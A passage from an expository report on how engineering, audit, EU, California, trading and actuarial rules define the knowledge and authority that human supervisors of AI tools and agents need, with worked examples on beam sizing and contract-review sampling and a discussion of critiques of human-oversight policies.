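The NSPE Board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A had the expertise to judge the text and had checked it carefully, but had put the client's private data into an open AI system without permission and had not credited the sources properly. The Board did not consider using AI to draft the design unethical in itself, but found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge. It saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI, just as there is none for other design software, unless the contract required it.

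The Board's opinion leaves open whether a thorough review of a finished AI design would have been enough, because Engineer A's review was plainly too shallow. North Carolina's rule suggests that it would not, because the rule requires the engineer to have control during the work as well as at the end.

### What NCEES has adopted

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its 2025 annual meeting. It says engineers should understand what AI can and can't do, and must not use it to practise outside their competence. They must also check its results independently before relying on them, and document the methods, data and assumptions. The statement does not specify how independent a check must be, and leaves the detailed rules to the state boards. It is still more demanding than the American Council of Engineering Companies' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), which says only that human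 review "may reduce or eliminate" published mistakes.

Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board and a doctoral candidate in structural engineering, offers investigators a framework with four principles in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). The principles are that AI is a tool engineers must choose and apply well, that technology is moving faster than the law, that guardrails are part of the work, and that administrative tasks are the safest place to start. Articles in the newsletter are not NCEES policy.

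Cornett would have an investigator ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it in the right way, under appropriate professional oversight, and accepted full responsibility. That is better than asking only whether the engineer used AI, but "appropriate" leaves the investigator to decide how much control was enough. Starting with administrative work is also sensible, but even there an agent could cause a serious error by sending a contractor an outdated drawing.

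NCEES's annual meeting in August 2026 had 96 motions on its published agenda, none about AI. The reports in its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) focus more on fraud, including criminals who use AI to steal engineers' identities. One motion would define a seal as representing that the engineer is "in responsible control of the sealed document". If NCEES adopted that wording, it would need to make clear that controlling a document does not replace controlling the engineering behind it. A companion motion would move the language on digital signatures into the model law, apparently without the condition of sole control.

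NSPE would extend the duties to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety. It says they should all meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. NSPE's proposal would cover the company that built a beam-sizing agent, whereas the seal does not.

### An agent sizes 300 beams

Suppose an agent sizes 300 steel floor beams for an office building. Each beam spans 9 metres, rests on a support at each end and carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide. Together the beams carry 8,100 square metres of floor.

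The agent takes the floor's own weight as 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms) and allows 2.4 for people and furniture. American engineers multiply these by 1.2 and 1.6 as safety margins, for a design load of about 8.04. Each metre of beam therefore carries about 24.1 kilonewtons. The greatest bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam, is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight, or about 244 kilonewton-metres.

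An engineer can check the agent's work in several ways without relying on the agent.

| Check | What the engineer does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads | Works them out from the client's brief and the building code | A floor designed for the wrong use | Errors in the later calculations |
| Equilibrium | Compares the total load with the sum of the forces at the supports | Lost loads, mistakes in units | A wrong load applied consistently |
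| Governing cases by hand | Recalculates the beams closest to their limits | A wrong formula, an undersized beam | An error in a beam nobody chose |
| Separate software | Rebuilds the model from the drawings and runs it again | Isolated errors in any of the 300 | Anything both models assume |

The equilibrium check takes minutes. The floors carry 8,100 times 8.04, or about 65,000 kilonewtons, so the 600 forces at the beam ends should add up to the same figure. If they come to 58,000, the agent has left out some of the load.

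The engineer should choose which beams to check by hand calculation and not just accept the agent's list of critical ones. In a less regular building, the engineer might choose the longest spans and the beams around a stairwell or under heavy equipment. The engineer also has to check how far the beams sag, because a long beam can be strong enough and still bend too much for the floor to be usable.

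A spreadsheet could recalculate all 300 of these simple beams in seconds, while a lawyer reviewing 300 contracts has no check that quick. But somebody would have to enter the spans and loads from the drawings and the brief, because importing them from the agent's model would carry over any mistakes in it.

Suppose the client intends to store archives on these floors, and the correct allowance is 6.0 instead of 2.4. The design load rises to 13.8 and the bending moment to about 419, 72 percent more than the agent designed for. All 300 beams are too weak. Yet the equilibrium check still balances, and the engineer's hand calculations match the agent's if they also use 2.4. Checking more beams would not reveal this error, although it would improve the chance of finding an isolated one.

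A wrong assumption about construction would be harder to notice. A concrete floor can stop the top of a beam from buckling sideways, but only after the concrete hardens. If the agent assumed that the floor always braced the beams, every beam might pass the checks for the completed building, and some might still buckle while workers poured the concrete.

Responsible charge is most useful against these shared errors. An engineer who writes down the use of each floor, the loads and the stages of construction before the agent starts has a chance to catch both mistakes before there are any beams to check. But if that engineer writes "office" by mistake, the agent will follow the instruction and the engineer's own checks will probably repeat the mistake. A second engineer who works from the client's brief without seeing the first one's figures would be more likely to notice that the floor is meant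 for archives.

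## Auditors: confidence in the system and review by the team

Auditing divides responsibility between a partner and a firm, whereas an engineer's seal makes one person answerable for a design. Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they contain material misstatements, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The partner who leads the audit answers for the opinion, and the firm answers separately for the methods, training and software it gives the team. Two groups therefore oversee an AI agent that reads contracts for an audit: the specialists who tested it for the whole firm and the team using it on one client.

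Two international standards set out this division. International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 1 requires the firm to identify what could damage the quality of its audits, respond to those risks and monitor whether the responses work. Technology is one of the resources the firm must manage. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 220 covers the individual audit and requires the partner to direct and supervise the team, review its work, and stay involved enough to judge whether its conclusions are sound. The partner may leave much of the review to experienced staff but must personally review the significant judgements.

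The UK has its own versions of both standards, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors there. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the firm and the partner keep full responsibility for quality when they use AI.

Auditors must also exercise professional scepticism. The international standards define this as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement and a critical assessment of evidence. A sceptical auditor who receives an invoice asks whether it is genuine and belongs to the right year. An auditor who receives an AI summary of fifty invoices should also ask whether the tool read all of them. ISA 220 has listed automation bias among the obstacles to scepticism since before ChatGPT existed.

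### Three ways an AI tool can damage an audit

In March 2026 the FRC published what it described as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), it wanted to set out good practice while firms were still adopting the tools, and was not reacting to poor audits. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mainly for the central teams that develop tools and methods, and it groups the risks to audit quality under three headings.

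One risk is deficient output. A language model may fabricate, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. In an agent, a model may also act as the "orchestrator", which interprets the goal, plans the work and combines the results, so its mistakes affect everything that follows. In one FRC example, a model repeatedly compresses its instructions to save space until it is working towards a slightly different goal. Small errors can also grow as one component passes its results to the next.

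An auditor's instructions can also cause a deficient output. Suppose an auditor tells a tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and combine the results. The tool does this correctly, but it misses a weakness that several controls share because the auditor didn't ask it to look for one. The overall assessment is therefore too favourable.

Another risk is that an auditor misuses a good output. In the FRC's example, a tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts and never checks them for other obligations that the company should have recorded as liabilities.

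The remaining risk is that the firm's methodology breaches auditing standards. An AI tool might examine every transaction in a ledger but provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor would get by testing a few by hand. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically. If the firm's manual treats them as equivalent, a team could follow it and still not have enough evidence for its opinion. A more skilled reviewer on the team might not prevent this, because it was the manual's writers who needed to understand the tool.

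### Trading one safeguard against another

The FRC describes four kinds of safeguard against deficient output:

- **System design.** The firm can divide a task into simpler steps, for example, or set rules on what an agent may do without authorisation.
- **Certification.** The firm tests the tool for a particular use before releasing it, including on unusual cases and known weaknesses. It may certify the tool again after an update that materially changes its performance.
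- **Staff education and governance.** Auditors learn when to use the tool and how to review its work, and the firm may restrict them to approved prompts.
- **Human review and oversight.** Auditors review the finished output, and oversee an agent by intervening at control points while it runs.

A firm can rely more on confidence in the system and less on review, or the reverse. If a tool has done consistently well in tests and trained staff use it as intended, the firm may reduce the review. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing reveals less about what the tool will do, so the firm may need more review. Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, told a conference that firms planning very thorough review could probably "tolerate a greater degree of errors" in testing, according to *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained* by DataSnipper, which sells audit software.

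A more reliable tool needs less review to reach the same final error rate. If a tool makes errors in 10 percent of cases and reviewers find 80 percent of them, errors remain in 2 percent of cases. A tool that makes errors in only 2 percent of cases would give the same result without review.

But while a firm can measure the tool's error rate during certification, it usually has to assume the reviewers' detection rate. The FRC suggests stricter rules for using a tool when reviewers may not reliably find its errors, but does not explain how a firm would find this out. A firm could use a seeded-error test, with planted errors like those suggested for Utah's renewals.

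### A contract review from upload to sign-off

The FRC's guidance includes one worked example of a tool with agentic features. When auditors test a company's revenue, they often read a sample of its customer contracts to check whether it recorded the income correctly. In the example, the tool chooses the sample by looking for contracts with a higher risk of error. The table follows the process through to the partner's sign-off, which ISA 220 requires but the FRC's example does not cover.

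| Stage | What happens | Where a person decides | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Specialists choose and weight the signs of risk, and test the tool on varied contracts | The firm approves the tool | A sign of risk that nobody thought of |
| Upload | The team supplies the contracts, and the tool divides and indexes them | The team checks that the client and contracts suit the tool | A side agreement missing from the files |
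| Extraction | A language model picks out terms such as refunds and bonuses | Only if the model escalates a passage | A refund right in unusual wording |
| Evaluation | The model assesses passages that need judgement | Only if the model escalates a passage | A misreading that the model does not flag as uncertain |
| Scoring | A calculator gives each contract a risk score, and those above a threshold become the sample | The team checks that the selection fits what it knows about the company | A risky contract just below the threshold |
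| Testing | Auditors test the selected contracts | The team decides whether the revenue is right | Errors in contracts outside the sample |
| Sign-off | The partner reviews the significant judgements and forms the opinion | The partner | A gap in the selection that the file does not reveal |

Suppose the client sells hospital scanners, and one contract lets the hospital send a machine back within a year for full credit. The client recorded all the income on delivery, which was probably too early. The contract never uses the word "refund", and the model overlooks the clause. The contract gets a low score, so no auditor reads it.

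The firm in the example does not require anyone to check the tool's classification of each contract. Instead, the team considers whether the selection as a whole makes sense and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing the sample. Auditors will discover a harmless contract that the tool wrongly selected when they test it, but they may see no sign that the tool left out a risky one.

The control points inside the process help only when the model escalates a passage. In the FRC's example, the model must do so when it lacks "appropriate certainty", and the firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts. But the FRC warns that these models can sound confident when they are wrong, and a confident wrong answer would not be escalated to a person.

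Much therefore depends on certification. Suppose the firm tests the tool on 60 contracts known to be high-risk and the tool selects all of them. By the rule of three used earlier for Utah's prescriptions, the tool could still miss up to about 5 percent of high-risk contracts. For a client with 200 such contracts, it could miss up to about ten.

A tool that misses far more could still improve the audit. Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts, 40 of them with revenue errors, and the auditors have time to test 100. A random sample would contain about two of the 40. A tool that put 60 percent of them into the sample would find 24 and miss 16. The FRC likewise says a firm may tolerate more deficient output if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is lower than with the alternatives. Auditors often choose contracts by risk already, so an experienced auditor's selection would be a fairer comparison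 than a random sample, but the tool might well find more errors than that too.

The random sample, however, lets auditors estimate the number of errors in all 2,000 contracts. Two errors in 100 suggest roughly 40 overall, though with a wide margin of error. Auditors can learn little about the other 1,900 contracts from the 24 errors in the tool's sample, because the tool chose its 100 for being unusual. A firm that treated those 100 as representative would have the methodology problem described above. Testing a few random contracts from the other 1,900 would help auditors judge how common errors are there and might also expose a fault in the tool. The FRC's example allows for other procedures on revenue but does not specify this one.

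This approach is much more permissive than California's guidance for lawyers, which makes them responsible for reviewing and approving all of an agent's outputs and decisions. The case is also an easy one because, as the FRC notes, people designed the entire workflow and the tool's freedom is limited to matters such as when to escalate. An agent that devised its own signs of risk for each client would be harder to certify, because the firm would not know in advance what to test.

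### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Under the FRC guidance, reviewers need the competence to identify potential deficiencies in an AI tool's output. Knowledge of auditing and accounting may be enough for some tools, but others need a specialist. Reviewers should know the tool's main weaknesses and check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. They may also need to form an independent view, for instance by drawing up their own list of risks to compare with the AI's.

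In the FRC's other worked example, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The summary can direct the auditor's attention, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system could make that unnecessary, but decided that the quality of current models was too uncertain.

The FRC's earlier *AI in audit* (2025) better illustrates the skill involved. In its example, a tool searches a retailer's journals (entries in its accounting records) for unusual ones that might indicate fraud. It flags several because their values are uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The auditors follow them up and find the values are correct.

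The auditors in the example do not stop there, as a less careful team would. They realise that if the flagged journals are normal, the similar ones that the tool did *not* flag may be the odd ones. They investigate those and find genuine transactions that the company has described wrongly. They can do this only because the tool shows which features made each journal look unusual, and because they understand that it compares journals with each other, so a large group of wrong entries can make the right ones stand out.

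### What firms record, and how well they certify

The same 2025 publication explains what firms should document. The firm keeps central records of what a tool does, when teams may use it, how the firm tested it and what training is available. Each client's audit file should record the version used, any settings or prompts the team supplied, why the tool was suitable and how its output affected the team's conclusions. It should also record how the team made sure the input data was complete, which is the best protection against omissions like the missing side agreement in the contract example. For widely used tools, the firm can keep more of the record centrally.

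If a firm buys a tool, the vendor may not reveal how it was developed. In that case, the FRC accepts that the firm may have to rely on an independent assurance report. Some vendors update their products continuously without version numbers. The firm then has to document how it ensures the tool is still suitable.

These arrangements avoid a lot of repetition, but the partner who signs the opinion may never see the test results. That is reasonable if the firm certifies its tools well. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest UK firms did this, using information they supplied in 2024. All six tested tools before release, but some lacked a documented policy, and only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification paperwork. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. The firms knew that AI brought risks their certification processes might not cover,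 and were still planning changes to address them. They may well have made those changes since, but a firm shouldn't rely on certification to reduce human review until it has done so.

### Judgement without thresholds

The FRC's guidance sets no maximum error rate and no minimum amount of review, so it is hard for inspectors to judge firms against it. If a tool missed 6 percent of the risky contracts in testing and the firm used it without checking individual classifications, an inspector who thought 6 percent was too high could not cite a rule that set a lower limit. The guidance also isn't binding, and the FRC still assesses firms against the ISQMs and ISAs. However, *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by Kingsley Napley, a law firm that advises auditors, recommends that firms compare their practices with the guidance because the FRC intends to build on it.

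A single threshold would make little sense, because an error matters less in a summary of minutes that the auditor will read anyway than in a selection of contracts nobody else will check. The 2025 guidance calls for firms to document the criteria they use to measure a model's performance, so inspectors can ask whether a firm set those criteria before testing, gave good reasons for them and kept to them. But two firms could accept very different error rates for the same task, and investors would have no way of knowing. According to DataSnipper, inspections run about a year behind the audits, and the FRC planned a review of generative AI at the eight largest firms for later in 2026.

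Daniel Clark chairs the technology board of ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he complains that the guidance gives automation bias only one paragraph. The guidance actually mentions it in several places, but always briefly, and leaves firms to work out how to avoid it. Clark worries more about AI's long-term effect on professional judgement.

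The FRC acknowledges that human expertise may erode over time but treats this as an organisational risk, outside the scope of its guidance. That is a serious omission, because its framework depends on competent reviewers. Junior auditors learn what a normal contract looks like partly by reading many of them. If a tool chooses the sample, they will mostly see unusual ones, and in ten years some of those auditors will be the partners deciding whether a selection "makes sense". Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* reports that Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, also thinks audits still depend on sceptical human judgement, but does not regard investment in AI as optional.

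Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, points out that smaller firms don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes. These firms depend on vendors, and Clark wanted more advice on what to ask them. McConnon has partly conceded the point, saying that the original focus on people who develop tools was too narrow because most firms buy their tools.

### The accountant's own duty

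The FRC's guidance is for firms, but accountants also have a personal duty under the international ethics code. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes this code, and many professional bodies, including ICAEW, base their own codes on it. Since December 2024, the international code has required accountants who intend to use a technology's output to determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose.

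The factors the code lists for consideration include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the inputs are suitable. They also include the firm's oversight of the technology and whether the accountant can understand and explain it, or has access to an expert who can.

A second-year auditor using the contract tool could therefore give weight to the firm's certification, but would need to know what it covered. Using the tool to search for leases would probably fail the test, even if it finds risky revenue contracts well, because nobody has checked how well it finds leases. The code allows for help from experts and the firm, which makes it clearer here than the FSMB's expectation that physicians understand the design and training data of tools their hospitals chose. But like the FRC, it does not specify how accurate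 the technology must be.

### The United States

American auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic records. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) states that the amendments do not address specific matters relating to AI, or how firms evaluate tools under their quality-control systems. The SEC approved the amendments that August, and they apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For most companies, the 2026 audit will be the first they cover.

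The amendments may still affect some AI tools. They specify what auditors should consider when investigating items identified in a test, and they require a procedure with more than one purpose to achieve each purpose. If a firm used a contract tool both to assess risk and to gather evidence about revenue, the tool would have to perform adequately at both tasks.

Quality control covers whether the firm tested the tool properly. The PCAOB's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than planned. Like ISQM 1, it covers a firm's technological resources. The PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments in September that let firms assign some quality-control roles to outsiders, choose the date of their annual evaluation and keep records for five years instead of seven. None of the listed changes concerns AI. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according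 to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page.

For AI itself, the PCAOB is still at the research stage. Christina Ho, then a board member, said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed principles for model validation, documentation and quality control (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). New leaders took over in February 2026 and asked the public what to prioritise. Dozens of replies put AI near the top (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

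In May the PCAOB's plans included research on whether it needed to act on the growing use of technology by auditors and the companies they audit, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). The PCAOB updated its research agenda on 30 September and approved a strategic plan on 19 November, but its *All Updates and News Releases* page lists no AI standard or guidance between those dates.

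The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), whose standards cover audits of private companies, has moved a little faster. Its Auditing Standards Board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*. In October 2026 the institute issued a non-binding practice aid for auditors. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid covers AI used by the company as well as by the auditor, and recommends that auditors find out early how far the company relies on AI in its financial reporting.

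An auditor would also do well to ask which model the company uses. If the company's software and the auditor's run on the same model, both might misread the scanner contract in the same way, and a match between their figures would then be poor evidence that the figures were right.

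## Rules that already say what the supervisor of an automated system must know

Lawyers, physicians, engineers and auditors mostly have to work out for themselves how much they must know about an AI tool before they supervise it. In other areas, legislators and regulators have set out what supervisors must know about high-risk AI in the European Union, automated decisions about consumers in California, trading algorithms, and actuarial models.

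### The abilities listed in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that supplies one must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
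- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A supplier could do all this and still sell the system to a company that assigns an untrained person to supervise it. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A breach can carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

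The Act doesn't define the necessary competence or require anyone to test it. The item on automation bias covers only awareness, and an overseer who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong answer. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

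Most agents that lawyers and auditors use fall outside Articles 14 and 26. The high-risk list covers AI that helps a judge research the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer draft a discovery response. It also covers software that ranks job applicants or prices life insurance, and many AI medical devices.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely, to organisations that supply or use almost any AI system. From February 2025 they had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller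 companies. The European Commission had proposed dropping the companies' duty entirely and having governments encourage literacy instead.

Under the old text, a regulator could have argued that a law firm's staff knew too little about their agent. Now a firm may comply by offering a suitable course, even if its lawyers learn nothing from it. The course must still take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system, so a general video about chatbots would be a poor choice for lawyers whose agent sends email.

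The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so an organisation using a high-risk system can't rely on the weaker Article 4 to excuse an incompetent overseer. One of the Act's original recitals, which help courts interpret it, lists "an adequate level of AI literacy" as part of the competence Article 26 requires.

But that duty does not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

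The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy an applicant-ranking system in 2027 and never have to assign it a competent overseer under the Act, as long as the design stayed the same. Companies and regulators will probably disagree about whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but organisations supplying or using older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

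The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to choose a competent person to oversee a high-risk device.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act still regulates too much. The description fits Articles 14 and 26, where only the dates have changed. It fits Article 4 less well, because the amendments removed the required level of literacy, and Article 4 was the only one of the three that applied to most professionals' agents.

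### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) contain a shorter test. They cover businesses that use technology to make significant decisions about people, for instance on housing or jobs, without human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
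- review and analyse that output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a large property company in California uses software to score 300 rental applicants, and an employee rejects everyone below 60. If the employee doesn't know what the score measures, never looks at the applications, or can't accept somebody who scored 55, the decision legally counts as automated. The company must then tell applicants about the software in advance and explain its decision if they ask. It must also let them opt out or offer an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the score and has the authority to change the decision. These duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

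Both the notice and the explanation must cover how the company uses the software's output in the decision. Under the regulations, the company may, for example, describe the role of a person who takes part in the decision but doesn't meet the test. A company that describes this role honestly will find it harder to present approval without scrutiny as a review.

A company that meets the test has none of these duties for that decision. The employment law firm Littler points out that employers can take a tool outside the rules entirely by ensuring meaningful human involvement. This gives them a reason to train reviewers, but also a reason to exaggerate what those reviewers know. The test does not require an examination, a set number of training hours or a minimum time per case, so an investigator would probably have to rely on training records, the reviewers' notes and how often reviewers departed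 from the score.

In its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a wider definition, which also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. The property company could therefore have had duties even if its employee fully understood the score. Businesses objected that the definition might include ordinary software such as spreadsheets, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Under the final version, the rules do not apply to the tool if its reviewer is competent, even if the reviewer follows the score in nearly every case.

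The reviewer must have authority over the decision but need not have authority over the system. If the software wrongly marks down everyone who has moved house often, the reviewer can correct each application they notice but may have no power to switch the software off.

### Trading algorithms

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an SEC order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending unintended orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. They had the authority to intervene but didn't understand the fault well enough to do so safely.

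The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), usually known by its number, 2017/589, has been in force for trading firms since 2018 and divides the required knowledge among staff. A firm must employ enough people with technical knowledge of its algorithms, its trading strategies, and how to monitor and test them. Compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate, and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the details. Risk and compliance staff also need the skills to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms.

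The firm itself has to specify the skills it needs, train staff who lack them and regularly evaluate staff skills, without an outside examination. If it buys its software, it remains fully responsible and must know enough about the product to comply. The FRC is less strict about purchased tools and accepts that an audit firm may have to rely on an independent assurance report.

Several controls limit what an algorithm can do if people misjudge it. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm or substantial update. Before deployment, the firm sets limits on such things as the price, value and number of orders. It records who made each material change to the software and who approved it. It must also have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must always have direct access to this or be able to contact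 someone who does.

For the overnight discovery agent, the equivalent would be a partner who approved its use, a cap on how many emails it could send, and somebody awake who could stop it. Stopping the agent would not retrieve emails it had already sent, just as the kill function can't reverse a completed trade.

American regulation puts more emphasis on individual qualifications. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Since January 2017, it has required registration for anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm for trading shares and similar securities, and for anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. To register, they must pass FINRA's examination for securities traders, the Series 57, and then complete continuing education every year.

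In a 2016 notice, FINRA explained that each firm should have someone who understood both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result would comply with the rules. It did not want every programmer to register. However, the registration exam, the Series 57, mainly tests knowledge of trading and its regulation, so a candidate could pass it without being able to tell which of a firm's servers was running old code.

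FINRA's examination is independent of the firm but doesn't test knowledge of the firm's own system, while the European rules require that knowledge but let the firm assess it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring an outside examination on the law and general risks, and a practical test on the system the person will supervise.

### Actuaries and other people's models

Actuaries estimate future costs for insurers and pension funds, often with models they did not build. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, in force in the United States since October 2020, covers this situation. An actuary who relies on somebody else's model should make a reasonable attempt to understand:

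- what its developer originally intended it for
- how it generally operates
- its major sensitivities and dependencies
- its key strengths and limitations.

An actuary who can get only limited information about a model, or can't fully understand how it works, should disclose how much they relied on it.

The item on sensitivities is especially useful because an actuary can investigate them without seeing inside the model. Suppose a vendor's model estimates an insurer's future claims at $50 million. The actuary raises the assumed cost of repairs by 10 percent and runs the model again. If the estimate rises to about $55 million, the model is behaving as one might expect. If it rises to $70 million, the actuary needs an explanation before using it. An auditor could similarly test a contract-reading tool by rewording a refund clause without changing its meaning and checking whether the tool still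 finds it.

The American actuarial bodies require their members to follow the standard, and the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints. But a "reasonable attempt" to understand a model may fail because the vendor refuses to explain it. The actuary can often still use the model and disclose that they relied on it. The client then knows that the actuary does not fully understand the model but is no better able to find out how it works.

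Standard 56 also does not expressly require the actuary to be able to stop the model. That makes sense when the model only produces an estimate for the actuary to use. If an agent used the same estimate to change insurance prices automatically, someone would need the power to stop the changes.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must know | How they prove it | Must they be able to stop the system? |
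|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People overseeing high-risk AI | Its capacities and limits, the risk of automation bias, how to interpret output | The organisation judges their competence | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI | No specific level | The organisation shows that it supported their learning | No |
| California's test | Reviewers of significant decisions about consumers | How to interpret and use the output | No set method | No, but they must be able to change the decision |
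| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Technical, risk and compliance staff at trading firms | The algorithms, in detail or in general depending on the role | The firm specifies skills, trains staff and evaluates them | The firm must, and compliance staff need access to the kill function or to someone who has it |
| FINRA registration | Designers of trading algorithms and their supervisors | Trading and its regulation | Outside examination and continuing education | Not a condition of registration |
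| Actuarial Standard No. 56 | Actuaries relying on others' models | Purpose, operation, sensitivities, strengths and limitations | Disclosure, and evidence if someone complains | No |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the supervisor finds. A trading firm could measure this in its regular staff evaluations, but it could also use a written quiz instead.

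### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm even when people follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, and some gave a person the final say. Others tried to make the person's role meaningful, such as by requiring them to understand the algorithm and be able to override it.

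Green starts from the claim that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and experiments on reviewers give it a good deal of support. If the claim is right, adding a person doesn't make a flawed algorithm safe but does make it easier to defend, because an agency can tell critics that a human makes the final decision. The agency may therefore adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When the tool causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved its output, not on the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it.

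This criticism applies especially to California's test. If the property company's reviewer meets the test but misses most of the software's mistakes, the applicants get little protection from the reviewer and also lose their rights to notice, explanation and opting out. The criticism applies less to the AI Act because a high-risk system must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, however good its overseer is. The European trading rules also require testing before deployment and limits afterwards, so a firm can't comply just by having a qualified person.

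Green would instead make the agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight worked. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Under this proposal, Utah would have needed evidence that physicians catch unsafe prescription renewals before it could count their review as a safeguard. The medical licensing board would also have been able to object before the system went live instead of three months later.

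One reply is that people do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other reasons for involving a person, such as giving an explanation, treating people with dignity, slowing a process down or taking responsibility. A patient might reasonably want a doctor to explain a refusal, even if the doctor rarely finds a mistake in the software's decisions. Like Green, Crootof, Kaminski and Price worry about adding a human without considering what that person can do, and they want lawmakers to specify the role and design for it. These are good reasons for some human involvement, but they don't justify a rule that relies on the person to prevent harm, as Article 14 partly does.

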